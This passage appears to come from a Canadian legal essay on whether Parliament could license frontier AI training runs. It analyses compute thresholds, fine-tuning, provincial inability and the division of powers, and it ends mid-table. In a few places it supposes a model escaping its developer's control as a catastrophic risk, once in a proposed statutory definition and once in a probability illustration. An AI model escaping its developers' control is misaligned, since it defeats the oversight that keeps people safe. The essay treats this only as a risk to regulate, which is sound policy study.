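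Publishing a model's weights is a hard case. Once the weights are on the internet, anyone can copy them and no later security measure will work, so publication has much the same effect as theft. A ban on publishing would bind only the developer, but it would deprive businesses and universities across Canada of a product they might want to use, which makes it look more like a rule about sales. The ban would be easier to defend if it applied only to a model that had shown a dangerous ability in testing.

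The narrow draft survives this objection with the conditions it lists, because they all apply to the developer. However, its text does not yet say that the list is exhaustive.

### A boundary that moves

The narrow draft's threshold is fixed, but the compute needed to build a dangerous model falls as researchers find ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. They call this algorithmic progress.

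The 2024 estimate of an eight-month halving time amounts to a fall of almost threefold a year, and newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the training methods. From three families of Meta's Llama models they estimated k at 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. When they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods, the factor was about 9. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60.

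| Annual fall in compute needed | Basis | What a 10^26 model needs after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Lowest estimate cited by Barnett | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 60 times | Highest estimate cited by Barnett | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

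The last column matters because the narrow draft bars cabinet from setting the threshold below 10^25. On the central estimate, training runs below 10^25, which cabinet could not cover, would match today's 10^26 models in little more than a year.

These figures are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, which means no fall, to 50. Two of the Llama families implied a factor of 4 or 5. The third implied 20, which they distrust but could not explain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move to the transformer design that language models now use and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scale. If this holds, a developer confined to small runs would not get the full benefit, and the threshold would go out of date more slowly than the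 table suggests.

A boundary can be legally valid even if it moves. In 1988, four judges of the Supreme Court of Canada accepted the line between salt and fresh water, which shifts with the tide. A compute threshold is easier to find, since on any given day it is a published number.

Lowering the threshold is harder to defend, because as cabinet extended the licence to smaller training runs that had become dangerous, the law would reach more and more ordinary users of computers. The university with 1,000 chips, which is years away from 10^26 operations, would pass 10^25 in about 290 days and 10^24 in about a month. A federal licence at 10^24 would govern much academic research, and the province could fairly argue that Parliament was now regulating computing.

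Leaving the threshold unchanged causes a different problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 each year. A company that trained at 10^25 and kept to that pace would cross 10^26 in about 20 months, but the leading developers would be far ahead by then. A fixed threshold would therefore come to cover companies that are no longer at the frontier, while missing dangerous but efficient models.

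Parliament should keep the floor for constitutional purposes, because a statute without limits would be invalid. The floor may miss some dangerous models, but the statute can still be valid, since courts do not rule on how well a policy works. If the floor proves too high, Parliament can lower it by amendment and defend the new figure with new evidence. Amendments are slow, though, and on the faster estimates Parliament would need one nearly every year.

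The regime Barnett recommends would lower the threshold and also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because such research makes the threshold less effective. A Canadian bill that included this restriction could not claim to address a specific matter, because it would require federal permission for much of computer science.

### What counts as training

The word "training" is also becoming harder to apply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways to improve a model without a large training run. A developer can let a finished model compute for longer on each question, use distillation, or fine-tune an existing model by training it a little further on new material. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

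The narrow draft adds together all the runs that contribute to a model, which is a mistake because it can require a licence for minor fine-tuning. Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and a small firm in Halifax fine-tunes the model on dental records using 10^22 operations. The original run contributed to the firm's model, so the total is above the threshold and the firm needs a federal licence. A company that trains a small model on the answers of a large one might need a licence for the same reason. On a literal reading, the narrow draft regulates much of the ordinary software industry.

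European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 address a similar problem. A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A Canadian bill could adopt that fraction. The firm in Halifax would fall far below it, but a developer that modified another company's model using half as much compute as the original training would have to count both amounts.

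This would leave gaps. Someone could strip the safeguards from a published model with very little compute and without a licence. The law also wouldn't cover longer computation at the time of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that such computation has become more important to performance, as has reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so the statute's definition of an operation can and should include it. The definition should exclude computation at the time of use. A licence for running models on a large scale would apply to companies because they had many customers, which is commercial regulation.

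### A price compared with a licence

The carbon Act used one tool, a price, and the 2021 majority said that much of its reasoning depended on the evidence about pricing itself. By contrast, a government can attach almost any condition to a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports letting only supervised developers train potentially risky frontier systems, and suggests making access to the newest AI chips depend on joining the scheme. Other governments might want licensees to hire locally, store data in Canada or offer their products in French.

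Ottawa has a strong answer to the claim that the national-concern power supports only pricing schemes. Two of the accepted national concerns, marine pollution and atomic energy, were regulated through permits and licences. The 2021 majority described the carbon-pricing power as significantly less intrusive than the one in *Crown Zellerbach*, under which a province could hardly use some of its own property without federal consent, but it did not suggest that the older case was wrong. Justice Brown thought that restricting Ottawa to pricing did little to limit its power, because the charges were meant to change how consumers and industries behaved.

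The older licensing powers were safe because their subjects, salt water and nuclear material, limit what a federal official can regulate, whatever the permit says. That protection does not carry over easily to frontier AI training. The carbon Act's subject spread through the whole economy, so its limits had to come from the regulatory tool it used. Frontier training also has unclear boundaries, but a licence has no limits of its own, so the statute has to set them. This seems to me the most serious of the five objections.

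It can do so with a closed list of conditions and narrow grounds for refusal. By contrast, Scassa found that the 2022 bill left cabinet to define which systems were "high-impact", how businesses should assess them and reduce the harm, and when harm was serious enough to report. A licensing bill written that way would be open to the objection Justice Côté raised in 2021. The narrow draft lists its conditions and limits refusals, but it should also bar cabinet from adding new kinds of conditions.

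### Frontier training beside nuclear power, toxic chemicals and the sea

Frontier AI training resembles nuclear activity in that both take place at a few large sites and could cause a disaster far away, and nuclear activity is already licensed. But a regulator can count fuel rods and detect radiation, and nobody can duplicate a reactor by copying a file. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Because a copy can cross any border unnoticed, Ottawa has a stronger argument that the danger is extraprovincial. Copying also weakens the boundary of the matter, since after a theft the dangerous object is no longer confined to the licensed site.

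The evidence is also thinner for frontier training than it was for nuclear energy. By the time the nuclear case reached the Supreme Court, there had been decades of weapons, accidents and treaties. No treaty that Canada has joined deals specifically with frontier training. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Canada signed in February 2025, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It treats AI as a broad subject, so it would help the province's case at least as much as Ottawa's.

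The province compares AI to toxic substances, and the comparison fits the broad draft well. That draft has a wide definition and a list that cabinet can extend, the features that troubled the four dissenters in 1997. The same dissent can help the narrow draft, because it left room for a law with measurable tests. A list of dangerous abilities, with published tests for each, would provide such tests for AI models. However, these tests are much less mature than those for chemicals, and a model may behave differently once people use it.

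Marine pollution is the closest match. Parliament chose an imperfect boundary, required a permit before any harm had occurred, and applied the rule inside provinces because the danger crossed their borders. Ottawa could even cite research on scaling to argue that frontier models have their own science, as Justice Le Dain said of salt water. But it should not rely too heavily on the case, because the case was decided by one vote and because Parliament would be choosing the 10^26 threshold itself, whereas the physical difference in the sea exists without legislation.

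### What happens to the two drafts, clause by clause

| Clause | Broad draft | Narrow draft | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fails, because safety, fairness and trust cover many provincial subjects | Survives, though "misuse" is loose | List the grave harms |
| Who needs a licence | Fails, because it includes sellers and users | Survives | None needed |
| Trigger | Fails, because it lists provincial activities and cabinet can add more | Fails in part, because it catches harmless models and small firms that adapt large ones | Exempt harmless runs and change how operations are counted |
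| Conditions | Fails, because they govern how businesses treat people | Survives only if the list is closed | Limit conditions to the licensee's own handling of the model |
| Refusal | Fails, because "the public interest" includes economic policy | Survives | None needed |

Four changes to the narrow draft would deal with the failures in the table:

1. Define a "dangerous capability" as the ability to give substantial help in making weapons that could kill large numbers of people, to disable essential services in more than one province, or to escape the developer's control in a way that could cause either result.
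2. Count a developer's own operations and those of its affiliates and partners. Count the operations of an unrelated earlier developer only where the new work uses more than a third as much compute as the original.
3. Require the regulator to exempt a run if the developer shows that it has no reasonable prospect of producing a dangerous capability.
4. Provide that a condition may bind only the licensee and may deal only with risk assessment, security, testing, evaluators' access, incident reports, internal use, and the publication of a model that has shown a dangerous capability.

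Developers would argue that their general-purpose models qualify for the exemption, and the regulator would have to judge what a model might be able to do before anyone has trained it. The statute should therefore require the developer to prove that its model qualifies. In practice, a company building a weather model could prove this, but a company building the next general-purpose language model could not.

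Striking out the invalid clauses would not save the broad draft, because those clauses carry out its purpose. Deleting the list of uses, the duties to people affected and the public-interest test would leave almost nothing to enforce. Nor would a court draft narrower clauses to replace them.

Putting both drafts into one statute, in the hope that the frontier part would survive alone, would invite a judge to describe the whole statute as a law about AI. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) notes how much of the 2022 bill was explicitly tied to economic development, and a combined bill would probably attract the same language. If the government wants federal rules on hiring software as well as a licence for frontier training, it should introduce two bills and defend each with its own evidence.

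## Show that the provinces cannot deal with it

A licence for frontier training could have a precise purpose, a closed list of conditions and a measurable trigger, and still fall under provincial jurisdiction. The second step of the national-concern test also requires provincial inability. A province is "unable" in the constitutional sense if it cannot protect its residents from another province's failure to act, even if it has expert officials, enough money and a good statute.

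In *Crown Zellerbach*, the Court treated provincial inability as one sign among several that a matter was single and indivisible. The 2021 majority required it in every case, because treating it as optional would remove much of the limit on federal power.

### What Ottawa has to prove

The Supreme Court of Canada now asks the federal government for evidence of three things:

1. **Incapacity.** The provinces, alone or together, lack the constitutional power to enact the scheme.
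2. **Jeopardy.** Leaving out one or more provinces would endanger the scheme's success in the rest of the country.
3. **Grave harm.** A province's failure to deal with the matter would have grave consequences outside that province.

Incapacity and jeopardy come from cases on Parliament's power over trade and commerce, in particular *General Motors v. City National Leasing* (1989). A vehicle-leasing company sued General Motors under federal competition law, alleging that GM gave a rival better financing terms. GM answered that a private right to sue for damages was a provincial matter. The Court upheld the federal provision, and Chief Justice Dickson listed five signs that a law concerns trade as a whole, the last two being incapacity and jeopardy. Competition law fits them well, because a cartel that one province tolerates can raise prices in all the others.

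A law under the trade power must be about trade, but a national concern can be about anything, so Chief Justice Wagner added a requirement of grave harm. He relied on the constitutional scholar Peter Hogg, who wrote that harm to other provinces helps to show that a national law is "not merely desirable, but essential". Either actual harm or a serious risk of future harm to life, health or the environment can satisfy the requirement.

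### Why inefficiency is not enough

One set of rules is nearly always cheaper for a national business than ten. If that saving were enough to justify federal jurisdiction, Parliament could take over insurance, building codes and the professions, and the provinces would have little power left. *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test* traces the courts' resistance to this argument to the *Board of Commerce* case of 1921, in which Viscount Haldane held that a desire for one policy throughout Canada did not give Parliament jurisdiction. Chief Justice Duff recalled in 1936 that nobody in that case had denied that the evil was real and general, or that suppressing it was important.

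The 2021 majority applied the same rule to carbon leakage, which happens when a business moves to a place with a weaker carbon price. The Chief Justice gave no weight to the jobs and investment that a stricter province might lose, since governments "routinely compete for business". He counted leakage only because the emissions would move with the business and keep harming people across the country. For the same reason, a developer's evidence about the cost of differing provincial rules would not help Ottawa defend an AI licence.

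### Justice Brown's objection

Justice Brown thought the carbon Act itself showed that the provinces could deal with the problem. The federal charge did not apply in any province that priced carbon strictly enough, so Parliament was inviting provinces to enact much the same scheme for the same purpose. If they had the power to do that, he reasoned, the subject belonged to them, and Parliament could not claim it under a residual power. He added that one province's refusal did not stop any other from cutting its own emissions. Justice Huscroft, dissenting in Ontario's Court of Appeal, had also argued that provinces had ample authority to address climate change, alone or in partnership.

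The Chief Justice replied that this assumed the provinces would use their authority. Without a federal law, nothing protected one province from another's decision to do too little. *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test* answers more directly that the provinces cannot do everything the Act does because no province may regulate another's emissions. It cites British Columbia's argument in the case that the inability lies with "the jurisdictions experiencing the consequences". British Columbia, for example, could not have priced Alberta's emissions, though Alberta always could have.

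This exchange reflects a deeper disagreement over what happens when a court recognises a national concern. *Seeing Double*, an article Leach and Adams published before the Supreme Court ruled, describes a "transfer theory", on which the subject moves from the provinces to Ottawa. On that theory Justice Brown's point nearly defeats the federal claim, since Ottawa should not take over a subject the provinces can handle. Leach and Adams argue that recognition usually adds a federal aspect and leaves the provinces their local one. A province can then price carbon for its own reasons while Parliament deals with the danger that another province will not. The majority's reasons are much closer to this view.

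Justice Brown had a stronger objection, which was that the majority's definition decided the question in advance. If the matter is "minimum *national* standards", the provinces cannot enact it, because no province can legislate for the whole country. He pointed out that Ottawa could claim hospital administration, or the teaching of 18th-century Canadian history, in the same way. The majority guards against this by requiring grave harm, which history lessons would not meet. Brown thought that requirement "almost uselessly subjective", and worried that it could allow federal rules on pandemics, dams and prisons.

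The same weakness would affect the narrow draft. Its matter includes minimum standards and harm across provincial borders, so the wording almost guarantees provincial incapacity. A judge who shared Justice Brown's doubts would ignore the word "minimum" and ask what harm a province would actually suffer if its neighbour did not require a licence.

### Licensing by agreement among the provinces

Each province could probably require a licence for training on computers within its borders, under its powers over property and civil rights and local works. But even if all ten passed identical statutes, any province could repeal its own after an election, because a legislature cannot bind its successors. In 2021 the majority adopted this reasoning from the 2018 securities reference, and it applies unchanged to AI.

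Justice Brown objected that a province can always withdraw from a joint scheme, whatever its subject, so the incapacity requirement excludes nothing. He was largely right, since provinces could also repeal identical laws on road signs. The federal case therefore has to rest on showing that a province's withdrawal would jeopardize the scheme and cause grave harm.

A developer could jeopardize provincial licensing by splitting a training run between provinces. The run described earlier uses 50,000 chips for 90 days and totals 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Suppose Ontario and Manitoba each require a licence above 10^26, and the developer puts half the chips in each province. If each province counts only the operations on its own territory, it counts 0.8 × 10^26 and neither licence applies. With the same rule in all ten provinces, a developer could spread a run of almost 10^27 operations across the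 country without a licence. Splitting a run is difficult but has been done. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

The example is weaker than it looks, because Ontario could forbid anyone to carry out *any part* of a run without a licence if the whole run exceeds 10^26 operations. That rule would still govern computers in Ontario and would count the rest of the run only to decide whether it applies, much as a province may consider worldwide income when setting a local tax rate. If Manitoba did the same, splitting the run between the two provinces would not avoid either rule. Splitting defeats careful provincial statutes only where one of the provinces requires no licence, and in that case the developer might as well do the whole run there.

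Relocation is therefore the real problem. If Ontario required a licence and Alberta did not, a Toronto developer could rent chips in Alberta without moving its engineers, whereas a cement company cannot relocate a kiln so easily. Justice Brown called the majority's evidence on carbon leakage equivocal, because the studies before the Court suggested that leakage was insignificant in most sectors. Evidence about training should be stronger, since a developer only has to rent its chips in another province.

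The contract could also go to Alberta, which in December 2024 announced a strategy to attract $100 billion of investment in AI data centres over five years. The following June, its grid operator limited new large connections to a total of 1,200 megawatts until 2028. An H100-class chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 50,000 chips need about 70 megawatts. Even under the limit, Alberta could supply about 17 runs of that size at once if developers used all the new capacity for training.

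Alberta would answer that courting an industry is different from refusing to regulate it. In 2021 Ottawa had evidence that cooperation on emissions had failed. Between 2005 and 2016 emissions fell by 22% in Ontario and 11% in Quebec but rose by 14% in Alberta and 10.7% in Saskatchewan, and the national total fell by only 3.8%. Saskatchewan withdrew from the joint effort within seven months of the Vancouver Declaration, and Ontario and Alberta later withdrew too. The three provinces produced 71% of the country's emissions in 2016.

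No comparable record exists for frontier training, because nobody has asked the provinces to license it. Ottawa could create one by proposing a model provincial statute and giving the provinces a year or so to respond. If two or three refused, Ottawa would have evidence that provincial holdouts could jeopardize a licensing scheme. If they all agreed, provincial law would cover the whole country, but Ottawa would find it much harder to prove that federal legislation was needed.

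### What a province or state can do to an outsider

American states provide the best evidence that a province could regulate frontier AI itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). An Illinois statute takes effect at the same time, and from 2028 it will make Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). These states have roughly the same constitutional rank as provinces, and they regulate some of the most powerful companies in the world.

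None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. Senator Becker's SB 27 would restrict how developers use their computing power, but it is still a bill. California has leverage that no province has, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. No state can bind another. OpenAI uses a very large data centre in Abilene, Texas, and Texas has no equivalent statute on frontier developers.

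A state or province can still regulate an outside company that wants to sell to its residents. New York's act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. Ontario could similarly require every developer that sells to Ontarians to show how it secured and tested its model, wherever the training took place.

In *Sharp v. Autorité des marchés financiers* (2023), the Supreme Court held, with one judge dissenting, that a Quebec tribunal could hear a case against four British Columbia residents. Quebec's securities regulator had accused them of a "pump and dump", in which promoters talk up a nearly worthless stock and sell it at the inflated price. The company involved had a Montreal address and claimed to have mining interests in Quebec, and some of the investors were Quebecers. The Court found a real and substantial connection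 between Quebec and the defendants. Provincial lawyers would cite *Sharp* to argue that provincial borders limit regulators less than Ottawa claims.

In the 1960s, chemical plants in Ontario and Saskatchewan released mercury into rivers that flow into Manitoba. A Manitoba statute made the polluters pay for the damage to its fishery, even if their home provinces had licensed the discharges. In *Interprovincial Co-operatives* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled four to three that Manitoba could not do this. Justice Pigeon called the pollution a problem "not really local in scope but truly interprovincial", a phrase a majority of the Court repeated in 2021. Quebec was able to act in *Sharp* because the scheme had touched Quebec and no other province had authorised it. If Alberta permitted an unlicensed training run, Ontario would be in Manitoba's position.

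Market access also fails in the case that matters most to the narrow draft. Suppose a developer trains a model in Alberta, keeps it in-house and guards it badly. It sells nothing in Ontario, so Ontario has no sale to regulate and no connection to rely on. If someone then steals the weights and uses them against an Ontario hospital, Ontario gains its connection only after the harm has happened. *Sharp* and the state laws are a strong answer to the federal government on models for sale but a poor one on unreleased models, so a careful federal brief would concentrate on unreleased models.

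### Where frontier training takes place

The argument so far assumes that companies will do frontier training runs in Canada, which the provinces could mishandle. No company appears to have announced a run there above 10^26 operations. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked and China had about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

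Canada's best-known developer of language models is Cohere, in Toronto. It has not published the training compute of its models, but a standard approximation gives an idea:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Command A, which Cohere released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters. To reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, Cohere would have had to train it on about 150 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text averaging somewhat less than a word. Meta used about 15 trillion for the largest Llama 3 model, so Command A was almost certainly well below the threshold. If Cohere trained it outside Canada, it is not evidence about Canadian training.

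That could change. In December 2024 the federal government committed up to $240 million to help Cohere buy computing power from a new data centre in Canada, and the Alberta projects could be far larger. Ottawa could use construction plans and chip orders as evidence of a serious future risk, but a province could fairly reply that its failure to license frontier training has had no effect so far, because no such training has taken place there.

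### The argument from "no measurable harm"

Alberta raised a version of this problem over carbon pricing and won in its own Court of Appeal. Olszynski, Bankes and Leach (2020), in *Alberta Court of Appeal Opines That Federal Carbon Pricing Legislation Unconstitutional*, record that Chief Justice Fraser wrote for three of the four judges who rejected the federal carbon pricing Act. They found no evidence that one province's handling of its emissions would cause "any measurable harm" to another. Four large emitters (the United States, China, India and the European Union) produced 55.5% of the world's greenhouse gases, so the effect on the atmosphere depended mostly on them. Justice Brown adopted the passage.

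The Supreme Court of Canada's majority pointed out that each province's emissions add to the total, and it gave three further answers to Alberta's argument. First, the argument would excuse every individual source on earth, since each is small beside the rest. Second, courts abroad had rejected it. In 2007 the US Supreme Court reasoned that cutting domestic emissions would slow the global increase whatever other countries did, and the Dutch Supreme Court endorsed similar findings in 2019. Third, the Chief Justice thought the global nature of the problem supported Ottawa's case, because only international efforts could solve it and a province that did nothing made it harder for Canada to keep its promises and to press other countries to keep theirs.

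These answers depend on greenhouse gases accumulating. The risks from frontier models do not accumulate in the same way, and whether a second model adds to the risk depends on which danger is at issue.

| Danger | What models trained abroad already make possible | What one careless run in a Canadian province would add |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A thief can attack any developer | Perhaps the easiest target, which would undo the precautions of stricter places |
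| Misuse | Anyone can use models released abroad, including downloadable ones | Very little, unless the Canadian model is more capable |
| Loss of control | A system that escapes elsewhere could cause harm in Canada | A separate chance of an accident |

Loss of control comes closest to the carbon case. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 unlicensed training runs abroad each have an independent 1% chance of ending in disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%, and one more run in Alberta raises it to 40.1%. The increase is small, but by the majority's reasoning in the carbon case, a small addition to a grave danger still counts.

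In *Constitutional Law and the Politics of Carbon Pricing in Canada*, a study from the Canadian policy institute IRPP, Sujit Choudhry argued that Parliament may address systemic risks, where one government's refusal to take part threatens grave harm to the rest. His main example was a climate tipping point, after which warming would feed on itself and nobody could stop it. An irreversible loss of control over AI has the same structure, so Ottawa could use his reasoning. It would lack comparable evidence, though, because nobody can measure the one-in-100 risk the way scientists can measure how each tonne of carbon dioxide affects temperature.

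Misuse is different because the chances are not independent. A person who wants help with a cyber attack needs access to only one capable model, which may well be free. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

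The lag limits the harm from theft as well, since a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. By a rough estimate, few runs would matter. If the compute of leading models grows 4.1-fold a year and better methods make each operation 6 times as effective, effective compute grows about 25-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold in three months and 5-fold in six. A Canadian developer with the best methods would therefore need nearly half the compute of the leading run to match a downloadable model three months behind, and about a fifth to match one six months behind. If the leading run used 10^27 operations, the example run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would fall short in both cases. It would need a federal licence, yet a careless province that let it proceed would add almost nothing to the danger from misuse or theft.

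This estimate applies a single benchmark lag to every ability and ignores the stronger models that developers keep private. Both points strengthen Ottawa's case a little, but only if someone is training such models in Canada. A stolen in-house model could be well ahead of anything downloadable, and even a six-month lead is valuable to an attacker while defenders are still fixing the weaknesses that a model can find.

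Federal lawyers would prefer the comparison with nuclear power, but it fails because a model's danger does not depend on where it is trained. In the nuclear case, Justice La Forest wrote that one province's poor regulation "could invite disaster" for people hundreds of miles away. A reactor is a single source of danger, like a model, and nobody in that case had to show that it added to a global total. But a reactor in another country does not endanger Manitoba in the way that one in Ontario does, so Ontario's failure to regulate its reactors makes a real difference to Manitobans. A dangerous model trained in Texas can harm Manitobans as easily as one trained in Ontario.

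On the facts of December 2026, grave harm is the weakest part of the federal case. Incapacity is nearly automatic, and jeopardy is plausible because developers can move training runs so easily. But a developer who can move a run from Ontario to Alberta to escape a provincial licence can also move it to Texas to escape a federal one. Justice Rowe wanted courts to have a "strong empirical base" before they found that effects outside a province put a matter beyond provincial power, and Ottawa does not yet have one for frontier training.

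### What would make one province's inaction grave

The position could change quickly if another country restricted training. Washington has considered giving itself the power to block unsafe models, and Amodei's outline would allow it to stop a training run. If the United States adopted either measure, a developer trying to avoid it might look across the border for cheap electricity and a friendly government. One province without a licence could then host the runs that American law had stopped. The harm would no longer happen anyway through training in Texas, and the other provinces could do nothing to prevent it.

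An international agreement would help in a similar way. *POGG and Treaties* (van Ert, 2020) argues that treaty obligations are relevant to provincial inability, even though they give Parliament no new power. In 2021 the majority gave weight to the danger that one province would cause Canada to miss its targets under the Paris Agreement. If countries agreed to license frontier training on condition that the others did too, one province's refusal could give the other countries a reason to stop licensing. No such agreement exists. The proposed Technology Stability Board would need to produce firm commitments on training before a court could treat it as an agreement of this kind.

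Parliament could also partly remove the weakness by extending the statute's exemption for harmless runs. The exemption could cover any run that the developer shows is unlikely to produce a model more capable, in the listed dangers, than one anyone can already download. The licence would then apply only to models that add to the danger. This would also exempt most runs that a Canadian company is likely to attempt in the next few years. Developers should still have to report a loss of control, because that danger does not depend on what other people can download.

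A second clause could delay the licensing requirement until the regulator publishes evidence that someone plans a covered run in Canada, or that another country has restricted training in a way that makes Canada attractive. Parliament often lets cabinet choose the day an Act comes into force. The government could also wait for that evidence before referring the question to the Supreme Court. If it did so today, it would be asking the judges to find grave harm in a province's failure to license an activity that, as far as the public record shows, no one carries out there.

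## Weigh the effect on provincial powers

Even if a developer planned a covered training run in Alberta, and a court accepted that the province's inaction would put the other provinces in grave danger, Ottawa would still have to pass the last step of the test, the scale of impact. In *Crown Zellerbach*, the Court asked only whether the effect on provincial jurisdiction was "reconcilable" with the division of powers. The 2021 majority required courts to weigh the intrusion on provincial autonomy against the harm of leaving Parliament unable to act.

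The change helps the federal government, because a serious enough danger can now justify a larger intrusion on provincial powers. In the carbon case, the danger was irreversible harm to the environment, health and the economy, with the worst effects in the Arctic, on the coasts and in Indigenous territories.

### Why judges are cautious

If courts recognize a matter as a national concern, Parliament keeps jurisdiction over it even after repealing the statute that regulated it. Only a constitutional amendment could return the matter to the provinces, which normally requires the consent of Parliament and seven provinces with half the population. The power is also exclusive, as Justice Kellock stressed in *Johannesson*.

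An exclusive federal power can limit provincial control over land use, as it has in aviation. In *Quebec v. Canadian Owners and Pilots Association* (2010), two landowners had built a private airstrip on protected farmland, and a provincial commission ordered them to restore the land. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that Quebec's farmland law could not apply to the airstrip, because deciding where aircraft land is at the core of the federal power over aviation. This rule is called interjurisdictional immunity. A province could fear that its planners would likewise be unable to block a federally licensed data centre. The Court has discouraged new uses of the rule since 2007, but a licensing bill should still state that a licence gives no right to a site, to electricity or to an exemption from provincial law.

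### How the carbon Act left room for provinces

The 2021 majority reduced the intrusion on provincial powers by keeping the area of exclusive federal jurisdiction small. Only Parliament could set the minimum national standards, but under the double aspect doctrine and the Act's backstop design, provinces could still price carbon themselves and use every other way of cutting emissions. The Chief Justice therefore said that the Act did not create "a blunt unified national system".

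Justices Brown and Rowe thought this freedom was illusory. Justice Brown wrote that provinces could use their powers only "in a manner that the federal Cabinet also likes", and Justice Rowe saw the Act as a means of supervising them. *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test* answers that the Act required nothing of any province. A weak provincial carbon price remained valid law, and the only consequence was that Ottawa could charge the difference. It compares this to income tax, where a province may exempt people from its own tax but not from the federal one. It also blames the Chief Justice for some of the confusion, because he wrote as if the Act forbade weak provincial prices.

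That answer is less convincing for a licence. A company can pay two charges and keep operating, but if Alberta approves a training run and Ottawa refuses it, the run does not happen. A licensing Act, even one that applied only as a backstop, could therefore override a particular provincial decision rather than add to provincial policy as the carbon Act did.

Justice Côté objected to cabinet's discretion to choose provinces, fuels and rates. She also objected to a clause under which cabinet's fuel-charge regulations prevailed over the Act. The majority replied that courts had accepted broad delegation for a century.

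*Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test* adds that cabinet's power over large industrial emitters had a built-in limit. At worst, a factory would pay the full charge on all its emissions, as it would have under the fuel charge. Under a licensing scheme, the worst outcome is refusal, so the wording of the statute has to limit discretion.

### A price and a licence

The majority considered it important that the carbon Act did not forbid any activity. A licensing requirement would forbid training until an official gave permission. Ottawa could avoid this difference by charging for compute instead. The example run of 50,000 chips for 90 days uses 108 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $216 million, and a 10% charge would add $21.6 million.

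A large developer would probably pay a charge on frontier training. Carbon pricing works because every tonne avoided helps, whichever factory avoids it. With frontier models, cancelling nine training runs does not make up for a tenth that produces a model capable of designing weapons, which is then stolen. Federal lawyers could therefore argue that a charge, though milder than licensing, would leave the danger in place. That argument is relevant to what the country would lose if Parliament could not license training.

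They also have precedents in the permit rule of *Crown Zellerbach* and the federal licences for pilots, airlines and nuclear plants. These show that courts can uphold a federal licence requirement, but also that the provinces can lose powers as a result. Quebec lost control over a farm airstrip, and Ontario lost control over labour relations at its nuclear stations.

The carbon charge raised the price of fuel for millions of people but intruded little on each of them. A training licence would cover very few companies but intrude much more on each. In its 2021 reasons, the Supreme Court didn't explain how to compare the two. Ottawa's best argument is that section 92 protects the ability of provinces to govern, and a rule for a handful of developers takes away little of that ability, as long as it leaves the rest of provincial law alone.

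### Provincial rules that a training licence would touch

Provinces already control much of what a frontier developer needs. The example run would draw about 70 megawatts, and since 2023 Quebec has required the energy minister's authorisation for any new connection of 5 megawatts or more. British Columbia passed a law in 2025 under which AI projects compete for 300 megawatts, and other data centres for 100, every two years. Ontario passed a law the same year to control which data centres may connect to its grid. Alberta has capped new large connections and announced a 2% levy on computer hardware in large grid-connected data centres, to begin at the end of 2026. Municipalities, which answer to the provinces, decide on land use and noise.

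A province can therefore stop a frontier training run today by refusing it electricity, without any law about AI. The narrow draft would leave that veto in place, but federal policy could mix the regulation of training with the regulation of data centres. Global News' *Ottawa lays out plan for AI data centres as community backlash grows* reported in September 2026 that Solomon acknowledged public concern about noise, electricity and water. If a training licence carried conditions on any of these, it would begin to resemble a federal permit for the data centre.

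Provinces can already use privacy law to regulate the data that goes into a model. Quebec's Law 25, its 2021 privacy reform, gives people the right to learn the main reasons for a fully automated decision and to put their case to a human. It also requires a business to assess the privacy risks before it sends personal information outside the province, so a Quebec developer might have to do so before federal evaluators took its records to Ottawa. The developer could comply with both the Quebec and federal laws, so there would be no conflict for paramountcy to resolve. In British Columbia, a court in 2024 upheld the privacy commissioner's order against Clearview AI, an American company that had collected images of residents' faces from the internet to build a recognition system.

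Ontario regulates AI in its own institutions through the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024, which lets cabinet require public bodies to disclose their use of AI and manage its risks. The province brought the Act's first sections into force in January 2025, but not the ones on AI. Since January 1, 2026, Ontario employers with 25 or more staff have had to say in public job postings whether they use AI to screen applicants.

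| Subject | What provinces control | Narrow draft | Broad draft |
|---|---|---|---|
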